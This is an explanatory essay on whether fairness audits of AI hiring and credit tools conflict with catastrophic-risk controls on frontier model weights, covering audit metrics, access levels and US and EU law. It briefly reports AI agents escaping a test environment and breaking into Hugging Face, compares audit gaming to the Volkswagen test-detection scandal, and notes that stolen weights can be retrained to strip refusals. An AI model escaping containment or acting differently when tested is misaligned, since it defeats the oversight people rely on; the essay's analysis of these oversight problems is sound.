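# Fairness audits and catastrophic-risk controls on access to AI models

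## Fairness audits, access controls and the levels of access

Employers, lenders and public agencies increasingly rely on AI systems when deciding who gets an interview, a loan or a benefit. People who check these systems for discrimination often ask for the model itself, the data that went into it and the records of its use. Companies that build the most capable models guard these same things, because a thief or a malicious customer could use such a model to help make a weapon or break into a computer network. When the two sides argue about access, they do not always mean the same kind of access or the same kind of system.

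### Models and systems

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Its *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Different customers can use the same weights to draft a contract, debug software or ask about chemistry.

A CV screener is much narrower. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) regulates hiring tools. It covers any computational process that issues a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, where that output substantially assists or replaces human discretion in an employment decision. A vendor could build such a tool on a frontier model by writing instructions for the model to rate each CV against a job description, adding software that extracts the text from uploaded files, choosing a cut-off score,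 and sending the applicants above it to a recruiter.

Only the first step of that process happens inside the model. If the vendor lowers the cut-off from 70 to 60, the share of women who get through may change even though the model's weights stay the same. An unfair result can therefore come from the model, the instructions, the cut-off or the recruiter. The evidence may be spread across several organisations, because the developer has the weights, the vendor has the instructions and the cut-off, and the employer knows who applied and who got the job. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly distinguishes model-level from system-level safeguards, and notes that some safeguards also concern "downstream developers", firms that configure their own AI systems.

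Many screeners contain no frontier model. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules under the law. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) covers statistical techniques in which a computer at least partly chooses the inputs and their relative importance, so a simple regression fitted to a firm's past hires would probably qualify.

### What a fairness audit measures

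In a *fairness audit*, someone outside the developer's team tests whether a system treats groups of people differently without justification. For New York's version, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) disqualifies auditors who have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, or who work for, or have a material financial interest in, the employer or the vendor.

The usual measures capture the difference in treatment, but whether that difference is justified remains a matter for argument. Three measures recur in the literature, and one invented example can illustrate them all. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a post, and someone can say, independently of the screener, which of them are qualified.

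| Applicants | Selected | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Men, qualified | 45 | 15 |
| Men, not qualified | 5 | 35 |
| Women, qualified | 30 | 10 |
| Women, not qualified | 5 | 55 |

Write Ŷ = 1 when the screener selects an applicant, Y = 1 when the applicant is qualified, and A for the applicant's group.

The *demographic parity gap* is the difference between the two groups' selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = men) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = women) = 50/100 − 35/100 = 0.15

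*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes a typical audit in which the auditor estimates this gap on a chosen set of cases and passes the provider if its absolute size stays within a tolerance ε. Our screener would pass at ε = 0.2 and fail at ε = 0.1, and the mathematics does not determine which tolerance to use.

The *impact ratio* divides one selection rate by the other instead of subtracting:

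selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group = 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70

American employment practice customarily treats a value of this ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact, a threshold known as the *four-fifths rule*. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, calls it the dominant legal test in the United States. It is still only a rule of thumb, and *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) notes that a ratio below 0.80 is evidence that discrimination may be occurring but does not establish it. The ratio and the gap use the same two rates but can give different impressions. If a firm selects 5% of men and 3% of women, the gap is only two percentage points but the ratio is 0.60. For tools that score applicants without selecting them, DCWP replaces the selection rate with a *scoring rate*, the share of a group that scores above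 the median of the whole sample.

*Equal opportunity* compares selection rates among qualified applicants only:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = men) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = women) = 45/60 − 30/40 = 0

So the same screener fails the four-fifths rule and satisfies equal opportunity exactly, because 60 of the men and 40 of the women count as qualified. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed the measure in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. A firm can reach parity by selecting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, which may well happen when it has little training data on the second group. Parity also rules out even a perfectly accurate predictor when the true outcome differs between groups. Equal opportunity avoids both problems, but it requires somebody to supply Y. If "qualified" means "rated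 highly by past managers", and those managers were prejudiced, a gap of zero is not very reassuring, whereas the impact ratio does not depend on their ratings.

Hardt and colleagues call such measures *oblivious* because they depend only on how decisions, outcomes and group membership occur together. In the example, an auditor can compute them from the eight numbers in the table, without knowing what the CVs contained or how the screener works. The same paper proves that all such tests are limited, because two situations that most people would judge differently can produce identical numbers. A group measure also cannot identify the particular applicants whom the tool wronged, which is Barach's complaint.

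Impact ratios can also be unstable for small groups. In a worked example from DCWP, a screener selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, for an impact ratio of 0.979, and no racial or ethnic group falls below 0.84. The rule also requires ratios for combinations of sex and race, and one of these, for Native American or Alaska Native women, is below four-fifths, at 0.789. The screener selected 7 of the 17 applicants in that group, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to about 0.90. The rule allows an auditor to leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data, with a written justification, so this group could be left out of the calculation.

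### What the access controls are for

*Catastrophic-risk controls* limit who can obtain or use a model, or parts of it, to prevent theft and to prevent misuse that could cause mass harm, such as getting help with weapons or cyberattacks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) separates "security mitigations", which are meant to stop outsiders from copying or tampering with the weights, from "deployment mitigations", which are meant to stop customers from using a released model's dangerous abilities. This distinction is common across the industry. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the published policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found measures against misuse in all twelve and weight security in eleven.

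The second aim depends on the first. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about nerve agents and can monitor for customers who keep asking. Google guards the weights because anyone who obtains them may be able to remove these safeguards. A thief can retrain the model until it stops refusing, and can run it on other servers, where the developer can't monitor its use.

These controls tighten as models become more capable. Google defines "critical capability levels" and varies its security measures with the level. A model reaches one such level, for instance, when it gives people with low to medium resources enough help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack to add to the expected harm at a severe scale. Google's framework requires no extra protection for a model that reaches none of its thresholds, such as a firm's in-house CV-scoring regression.

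In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) notes that most frontier frameworks have no threshold for discrimination. The two exceptions Silva names are NVIDIA's framework, which covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

### Four levels of access

"Access" can mean anything from a web form to a hard drive containing the model's weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into four main levels, three taken from security and software testing and a fourth that the paper adds.

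With *black-box access*, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. That is enough to run a test set. For example, an auditor could submit a thousand pairs of CVs, identical except for a man's name on one and a woman's on the other, and count how often the screener treats the two differently. But if the vendor has placed a filter in front of the model, the auditor sees only their combined result and cannot study the filter and the model separately.

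*Grey-box access* adds some internal values, such as the probabilities of output words, and has many levels. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) illustrates the first few. Its auditor has a budget of 4,000 queries and sees either bare decisions, the scores behind them, or the *logits*, the raw numbers that the model converts into scores. Scores show how close a decision was. Two rejected applicants with scores of 0.49 and 0.05 look the same to an auditor who sees only the rejections.

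*White-box access* lets the auditor work with the model's weights and internal activations, the values the network computes between input and output. The auditor may also *fine-tune* the model (train it further). With this access, the auditor can look for the mechanism behind a bad result, for example by checking whether some part of the network tracks an applicant's sex even when the CV doesn't state it.

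Casper and colleagues also describe *de facto white-box access*, an arrangement just short of full white-box access, in which the auditor can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy the weights. They class it as a very light shade of grey-box access. In their comparison, it permits every technique that full white-box access does, including fine-tuning. The restriction on copying matters because controls against theft are meant to stop the weights from being copied.

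*Outside-the-box access* covers material about the system, such as training data, code, documents and logs. It lets an auditor trace a disparity to its source, such as a training set in which nearly all the successful candidates were men. It is separate from white-box access rather than a level above it. An auditor might have every document a developer wrote but be unable to query the system, or have the weights but know nothing about where they came from. Outside-the-box access also varies in quality, from a model card (a short standard summary of a model) to complete records of training and testing.

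The New York audit falls mostly under this last heading. In DCWP's example, the vendor gives the auditor records of past selections from several employers, and the auditor calculates the ratios from these records without submitting any CVs to the tool. Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits generally need more than black-box access, but whether fairness audits do is a separate question.

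### Two research communities

Fairness auditing developed within AI ethics, and catastrophic-risk controls within AI safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the ethics side to critical theory, the social study of science and applied ethics, with transparency among its core values. The best-known early results in AI ethics came from researchers who examined products already in use and found, for instance, that face-analysis software made more errors on some groups than on others. People with that history tend to assume that closed systems hide something. The safety side began with philosophers who worried that humans might lose control of a superintelligent machine. If the danger lies in what a model can do, each new holder of the weights looks like an added risk, and the natural instinct is to limit who has them.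 The two communities rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties stay within one of them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, classed 95.4% of 3,555 papers as not engaging with the other side, although they also found that both sides worry about transparency.

Silva analysed 69,290 conference papers and found that 37.6% of safety papers examine the internals of models, against 2.2% of ethics papers. Audits supply evidence in 4.9% of ethics papers and 0.4% of safety papers. The exact figures deserve some caution because a language model coded the papers from their titles and abstracts, and "ethics" here includes privacy and many other topics besides fairness. But the gap in the use of internals is very wide, which suggests that safety researchers have the most day-to-day use for white-box access.

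## The argument that the two demands conflict

The claim that either fairness audits or catastrophic-risk controls must give way rests on three premises:

1. A credible fairness audit needs the model's weights, its training data or its usage logs.
2. Preventing a catastrophe requires developers to withhold those things.
3. No arrangement lets an auditor use them without holding a copy.

If all three are true, an auditor can get what the audit needs only by weakening the controls.

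Because of the "or" in premise 1, someone could defend both premises without showing that the two demands conflict. Suppose an audit of a CV screener needs only the logs, and the controls cover only the weights. The logs would support premise 1 and the weights would support premise 2, but the auditor could have the logs without breaching the controls. The argument works only if the auditor needs something that the controls withhold.

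Premise 1 is false wherever an auditor can reach a sound verdict from records of past decisions, as New York's auditors try to do, or by sending the model test inputs. Premise 2 is false of anything useless to a thief or an attacker, such as a spreadsheet of last year's hiring decisions, and of weights that are already public.

Premise 3 is the easiest to refute as stated, because one working arrangement is enough. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a pilot at the French video platform Dailymotion. The company put its data on a secure server and gave outside researchers mock data to write their code with. It then reviewed the code and let it run on the real records. The researchers learned that the recommendation algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos, without seeing the records themselves.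 A weaker version of premise 3 is still worth debating, namely that no arrangement yet lets auditors run every test they might want on a frontier model's weights, at full scale, without seeing the weights.

### Four reasons for secrecy

Companies and agencies also give reasons other than catastrophic risk for refusing access. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists risks to security, personal privacy and trade secrets as separate drawbacks of transparency, and people who run decision tools often add that applicants will game the system. Each reason involves keeping information from different people, so each calls for a different remedy.

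Trade secrets are kept from competitors. *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* (2020) explains that US federal law treats information as a trade secret only if it is not generally known, is valuable for that reason, and is reasonably protected. Neither a judge nor an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement is a competitor. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes a judgment about an Austrian who was refused a phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the customer may see. A national law may not rule out access in general just because a trade secret is at stake.

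To protect the privacy of the people in the data, a company can remove names, publish only totals, or run the auditor's code where the records already are. A confidentiality agreement helps less here, since the applicants never agreed to let the auditor read their files.

The worry about gaming concerns the applicants or claimants themselves. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argued that people can game such systems in only a narrow range of situations. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, give four conditions that must all hold: the system relies on loose stand-ins for what it is meant to measure, the disclosure concerns features that people can change to improve their chances, the change is worth the effort or expense to them, and it raises their score without making them more deserving. For example,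 applicants can paste in a keyword that a screener rewards without becoming better candidates, whereas getting a nursing licence because the screener rewards it does make them better candidates. In any case, a simple remedy is to let an auditor who is not applying for the job see everything.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) gave this reason for withholding results from a fairness analysis of a model that picks out benefit claims for fraud checks. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, the department released the analysis under freedom of information law but blacked out which age groups the model was more likely to single out wrongly, and how it treated different nationalities. Officials said they wanted to stop people gaming the system. The department later published similar disparities in *Universal Credit Advances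 Model* (2025). The model referred non-UK nationals for checks more often than UK nationals, although staff who reviewed the referrals were no more likely to reject them. The original worry had some basis, because fraudsters can lie about their circumstances, but the department evidently decided to accept the risk.

Secrecy meant to prevent catastrophic risks is aimed at thieves and malicious users. A confidentiality agreement does little against them because it binds the auditor who signs it, not someone who breaks into the auditor's computer. Good security at the auditor's end, fewer copies of the model, or a way to test the model without copying it would address this threat.

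A single refusal can mix these reasons. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". OpenAI did not say which reason applied to which item. A confidentiality agreement with an auditor might have satisfied the company if it withheld the details of dataset construction for competitive reasons, but if it withheld them for safety, it would have had to ask how well the auditor could protect them.

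Training data is an especially hard case. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a dataset may be expensive to assemble, may contain personal information, and may be kept closed as a defence against copyright claims. No encryption scheme will satisfy a developer worried about copyright claims, or a vendor that suspects its screener is biased, because both fear what the audit would find. Only a legal duty to submit to the audit is likely to help in these cases. Beers and Toner make a similar point about pilots that the nonprofit OpenMined ran with its partners, in which the owner could still turn down any research question.

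Outsiders often can't tell whether a company's reason for withholding information is good or merely convenient. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that companies can assert trade secrecy with very little outside check on whether the law supports the claim, and proposes that auditors list the documents they requested but did not receive. Cofone and Strandburg would start with error rates and outcomes for each group, which don't help competitors or people trying to game the system. A large disparity would create a presumption in favour of more disclosure, which the company would have to rebut. Their proposal addresses trade secrets and gaming, but it seems to carry over to catastrophic risk, since knowing the rate at which a tool selects women wouldn't help someone build a weapon.

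### A named auditor or the whole public

All four worries become more serious when everybody has access instead of one auditor, but there is still a strong case for publishing the weights. A company that chooses its auditor can choose a lenient one, and a company that grants access can withdraw it. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, report that corporate pressure ended an investigation of Instagram's algorithms by AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning organisation. Nobody can stop an audit in that way when the weights are on the auditor's own machine. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that publication lets civil society, regulators and other developers look for biases and check a developer's claims against what the model does. Cofone and Strandburg call public disclosure the gold standard, partly because every intermediary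 has its own interests, starting with who pays for the work.

The case for selective access is that nobody can recall a leaked copy of a model. A developer that keeps its weights closed can still publish them later, but it cannot withdraw them once they are published. As Tse and colleagues point out, a single person who strips the safeguards can pass the altered version on to many others. This is a reason to start with a few named auditors and widen access later. The delay also does harm, though, because widening access later does not give the job to an applicant whom a biased tool has already rejected.

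Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, question how much public scrutiny achieves. It helps open-source software because people can read the code, check that it produced the program they are running, and fix it. All three are harder with language models. Nobody can read a model's behaviour off its weights, users cannot in practice confirm that the published data produced those weights, and there is no cheap and robust way to patch a flaw. These are good reasons to doubt that the public will find a backdoor, but they matter less for a fairness audit, because a member of the public can submit pairs of CVs and count the results without understanding the weights.

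Advocates of openness sometimes reply that secrecy is poor security. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that "security through obscurity" will not work for AI. But that warning applies to secrecy about how a system works and about its known flaws. Guarding the weights is more like guarding a key, which people generally keep secret even when they want to show that the lock is sound.

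### Three cases

Suppose a vendor's hiring tool sends each CV to a frontier model through the developer's interface and gets back a score. An auditor can calculate selection rates from the employer's records or submit test CVs through the vendor's tool. Neither method needs the model's weights, so the developer can keep guarding them during the audit. The danger of frontier models is therefore not a valid reason for the vendor to turn the auditor away.

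The auditor may still face other obstacles. The records contain personal information, but Zaccour and colleagues found in simulated audits that anonymising or trimming individual records can greatly increase the auditor's errors. The vendor may claim that its instructions and cut-off are trade secrets. The developer may also replace the model behind the interface, in which case an audit done in March would no longer describe the tool in use in June. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, so that the auditor could see whether the model had changed without learning anything else about it. The weights matter only if the auditor finds a disparity and wants to trace it to a mechanism inside the model.

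**A model restricted for its cyber abilities.** In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had risen so sharply. It later released a newer model in two forms. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Premise 2 applies much more broadly here than in the hiring case. The developer must restrict who can send prompts to Mythos 5 at all, so even a black-box audit needs the developer's permission.

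A fairness auditor rarely needs a model that can break into networks. Someone who wants to know how the model rates CVs can test the public version. The same auditor could also check whether the safeguards refuse legitimate security questions more often when the writer's English is poor, which would be a fairness problem caused by the controls. Results from the public version may not apply to the restricted one, because the safeguards change how the model behaves. This matters if trusted partners start using the restricted version to make decisions about people, because the auditor would then need access to the version that the security team wants to restrict. It matters much less while the partners use it to look for software flaws.

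Tracing a disparity to its source would be difficult even in the public form. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article on the release, reports that Anthropic has not disclosed the training data or methods.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so premise 2 does not describe what its developer does, and an auditor can carry out white-box tests without asking the developer. The training data may still be unavailable. *OPEN-1B* (2026) notes that developers of open-weight models such as Qwen and DeepSeek leave their data and methods opaque to varying degrees. The developer also cannot hand over complete usage logs, because it cannot see what people do with their copies. If a bank downloads the model and retrains it to assess loans, the auditor must get the altered weights and the logs from the bank.

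Open weights therefore help more with auditing a model than with auditing the systems built on it. They also make flaws harder to fix. Tse and colleagues warn that a bias in a widely used base model can spread to many applications, and a corrected version helps only where the firms running those applications install it. The developer has to settle the question of catastrophic risk before release, because it has very few controls left afterwards.

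### Secrets on both sides

So far only the company has had something to hide. Bucknall and colleagues argue that the auditor does too, and they define the problem with sets. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E and R_M are the same things in the other direction. There is a *privacy problem* if either

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ or P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

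and a *mutual privacy problem* if both hold. Premises 1 and 2 together imply that P_M and R_E overlap. The reverse doesn't follow, because P_M also includes commercial secrets that have nothing to do with catastrophe.

The test is the main thing an evaluator has to keep secret. An auditor who submits a thousand pairs of CVs through a vendor's interface reveals them to the vendor, which could train on them and pass next year's audit without treating real applicants any better. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars detected the official test from signs such as steering-wheel position and speed, and ran their emission controls properly only during the test. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect the test this way, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

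The developer wants to know that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and protecting sensitive information. The obvious way to check is to watch what the evaluator does, but that may reveal the test. Evaluators now mostly work through an interface that the developer runs, and a promise not to keep their queries is hard to verify. For this reason, the creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, let OpenAI's o3 model attempt only a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld the fully private set. Evaluators are also in a weak position to ask for more, because evaluations are mostly voluntary and the developer can walk away. Bucknall and colleagues add that a badly drafted legal requirement could shift the advantage to evaluators and compromise the model's security.

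Bucknall and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that the public should be able to see how evaluators work, because otherwise nobody will know whether the evaluations are any good. They have some sympathy with this, and suggest that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators, who could be more open about less sensitive subjects. The second is that developers know their models best and could help evaluators. Anthropic said after one outside evaluation that it could have made the work more effective if it had known more about the approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can share their knowledge with evaluators without seeing the test, and that some duplicated effort may be acceptable for the sake of independence.

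Their position paper does not measure how often developers exploit what they see. The problem is also less acute for some fairness audits. New York's auditors apply a published formula to past decisions, so they have no secret test to protect. Auditors who write their own test CVs do have one, so for them an arrangement that refutes premise 3 must hide the CVs from the developer as well as keep the developer's weights hidden. Bucknall and colleagues identify a neutral intermediary, cryptography and secure hardware as possible ways to do this. In an early hardware trial that Beers and Toner describe, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic kept the test questions and the weights hidden from each other, but the questions and weights were public stand-ins, and the model was GPT-2, which is small and long outdated.

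## What laws require to be shown and to be protected

A company can refuse an audit without a good reason unless a law requires it to cooperate. Laws against discrimination mostly apply to firms that build or use tools for decisions such as hiring, while laws on catastrophic risk apply to developers of the most capable models. In December 2026, the main security duties already applied, but Colorado's fairness law was still weeks from taking effect and the EU's rules on bias in hiring tools were a year away.

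### Fairness laws

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has allowed an employer or employment agency to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the previous year and a summary of the results is public. The summary gives selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. Candidates who live in the city must get at least ten business days' notice that the employer will use the tool. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

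The auditor needs past decisions or test data to calculate the ratios. The law does not require anybody to supply weights, source code or training data. Because it binds the employer, it gives the auditor no power to compel records from a vendor. The vendor does have a commercial reason to cooperate, since customers in the city cannot lawfully use the tool if no auditor can test it.

Colorado passed a broader AI law but replaced it with a narrower one before it took effect. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the governor signed the original general AI law in May 2024, and its start date later moved from February 2026 to 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. A pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it further, according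 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

*Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (DLA Piper, 2026) explains that the law replacing Colorado's AI Act drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (Goodwin, 2026) reports that it also drops the impact assessments. The new law requires no outside audit. A developer must tell the businesses that use its tool what the tool is for, its known limits and the categories of data used to train it. When the tool has materially influenced a decision against someone, the business has 30 days to describe the tool's role. The person can then ask for a human to review the decision, and the reviewer must be able to understand the main factors behind the tool's output "without requiring disclosure of proprietary source code, model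 weights, or other trade secrets".

Developers and businesses can withhold trade secrets under the Colorado law, but they must disclose that they have done so. They must also keep records for three years, and the developer's records must identify each version of the system, which would help an investigator work out which version rejected an applicant. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Someone who alleges discrimination can still sue under the state's older anti-discrimination law, and a court could then order the company to produce evidence that the new law lets it withhold.

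The EU's AI Act regulates more of a system's development. Its strictest product rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring and credit assessment. Article 10 requires the provider, usually the developer, to examine the system's training, validation and testing data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) explains that Article 72 also requires the provider to monitor the system once it is on the market, including for discriminatory outputs, but does not specify how.

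These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus, came into force. It postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for employment and credit, as the National Law Review notes, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The delay also leaves more systems outside the rules, because a hiring tool already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

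The omnibus also changed who may use sensitive data to look for bias. Measuring bias by ethnicity requires data on ethnicity, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) normally forbids companies to process. Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. He and colleagues objected that the exception covered only the development phase, not checks on a system in use. Article 4a has replaced Article 10(5) and extends the permission to businesses that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. It already applies, so companies may look for bias in this way more than a year before Article 10 obliges them to.

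Article 4a's exception applies only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate, the company deletes the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, and no "other parties" receive or access the data. The last condition appears to stop a company from using the exception to give sensitive records to an outside fairness auditor, though a lawyer might argue that an auditor working on the company's behalf is not another party. While this is unsettled, methods that compute a result without revealing the records look especially useful in Europe.

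### What European regulators can see

National regulators can obtain much more than a New York auditor. *Article 74*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, gives them "full access" to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and testing datasets, as far as their tasks require. To get source code, they must make a reasoned request, need the code to assess whether the system complies, and have either exhausted tests based on the data and documents or found them insufficient. Under Article 77, public bodies that enforce equality law can request documents through these regulators and keep any existing power to ask companies directly.

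Some systems also need a certificate from a *notified body*, an organisation that a government has designated to check products before sale. Annex VII of the AI Act gives this body access to the trained model, "including its relevant parameters", if it needs that access to assess compliance and all other reasonable means have failed. A neural network's parameters include its weights. This procedure covers some biometric systems, such as face recognition, and the omnibus applies the same clause to AI in many regulated products. Hiring and credit tools don't go through it, because their providers assess compliance themselves.

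If a national regulator investigates a hiring tool that a vendor built on another company's frontier model, the vendor cannot hand over weights or training data it doesn't have. Article 25 requires the vendor and the model's developer to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the vendor needs to comply. The omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines, but it kept an exception in a neighbouring rule on firms that adapt another provider's general-purpose system to a high-risk use. The original provider normally has to help such a firm with documents and targeted access for testing, but not if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A developer could specify this in its terms of service.

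A regulator that still can't get what it needs can ask the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. A recital reproduced by Springlex, an online copy of EU law, describes this situation. Under *Article 75, EU AI Act*, the AI Office must within 30 days send the information it considers relevant. The regulator gets information about the model, but not necessarily the model itself.

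Oversight is simpler when a frontier developer sells its own hiring tool, because the omnibus makes the AI Office the sole regulator of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The office can use the powers over datasets and source code in Article 74, order the company to give access to the system and explain it, and inspect the company's premises in the EU.

### Security laws and commitments

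Article 55 of the AI Act binds far fewer companies than Article 10. It applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). These providers must test their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models that were on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

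Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary and dates from July 2025. Under its Safety and Security chapter, a developer sets a security goal that specifies which attackers it intends to stop, including non-state outsiders and company insiders. The developer protects the model's weights until it publishes or securely deletes them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download, so the chapter doesn't justify keeping weights secret when stealing them would give a thief nothing new.

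California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers who have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. They can redact the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years.

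SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the definition is narrow. It did not cover the incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, does include outside auditors. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so they may well choose their auditors before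 they know what standards the auditors will apply. A commitment to hire an auditor also does not determine how much of the model the auditor will see.

Congress could make such commitments legally binding. Goyal and colleagues mention proposed federal legislation that would require audits of frontier AI companies. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a bill and has no legal force unless Congress passes it.

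### Clauses meant to reconcile the two

Article 78 of the AI Act lets authorities see secrets on condition that they protect them. It binds the Commission, national regulators, notified bodies and everyone else involved in applying the Act. They must keep trade secrets and source code confidential, request only the data they strictly need, keep it secure, and delete it when they no longer need it. The article doesn't entitle a company to refuse a proper request because the material is sensitive.

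The European Commission has the strongest power to inspect a frontier model. *Article 92*, in the Commission's consolidated text, lets it evaluate a general-purpose model to check that the provider complies with the Act, if documents and answers to questions have not been enough, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that providers that refuse access face fines.

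Article 92 mentions source code but not weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, makes clear that the Commission may request access to the weights, to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and to the system's internal state while it runs. Access can extend to every level that the provider's own employees have, and the provider may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

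The same regulation protects the provider's secrets by requiring the Commission to consider an expert's information security before appointing them, and by allowing it to dismiss an expert who fails to keep secrets safe. It also protects the test by letting the Commission require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's access. This addresses the evaluator's half of the mutual privacy problem that Bucknall and colleagues described, but makes it harder for the developer to check the evaluator's conduct.

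Article 40 of the Digital Services Act extends data access to researchers outside government. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure, and then sends the platform a reasoned request. Their research must concern systemic risks, which include harm to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. If access would seriously weaken its security or expose trade secrets, the platform has 15 days to ask the regulator to change the request. It must propose another way to provide the data, and the regulator decides.

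Rules under Article 40 that took effect in October 2025 let the regulator require a *secure processing environment*, a controlled system whose operator supervises what researchers do with the data, including what they download. European law thus already provides for an auditor who uses sensitive material without holding a copy, which premise 3 of the conflict argument rules out. However, these rules cover the data of large platforms, so they apply to a frontier developer only if it runs such a service.

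### Weights and priorities in the legal texts

| Law and status in December 2026 | Material demanded | Recipient | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144, in force | Past decisions or test data; a summary of the results | Auditor; the public gets the summary | The summary gives group figures only |
| Colorado SB 26-189, from 1 January 2027 | Documentation, notices and explanations | Businesses that use the tool; people it affects | Trade secrets exempt; human review requires no disclosure of weights |
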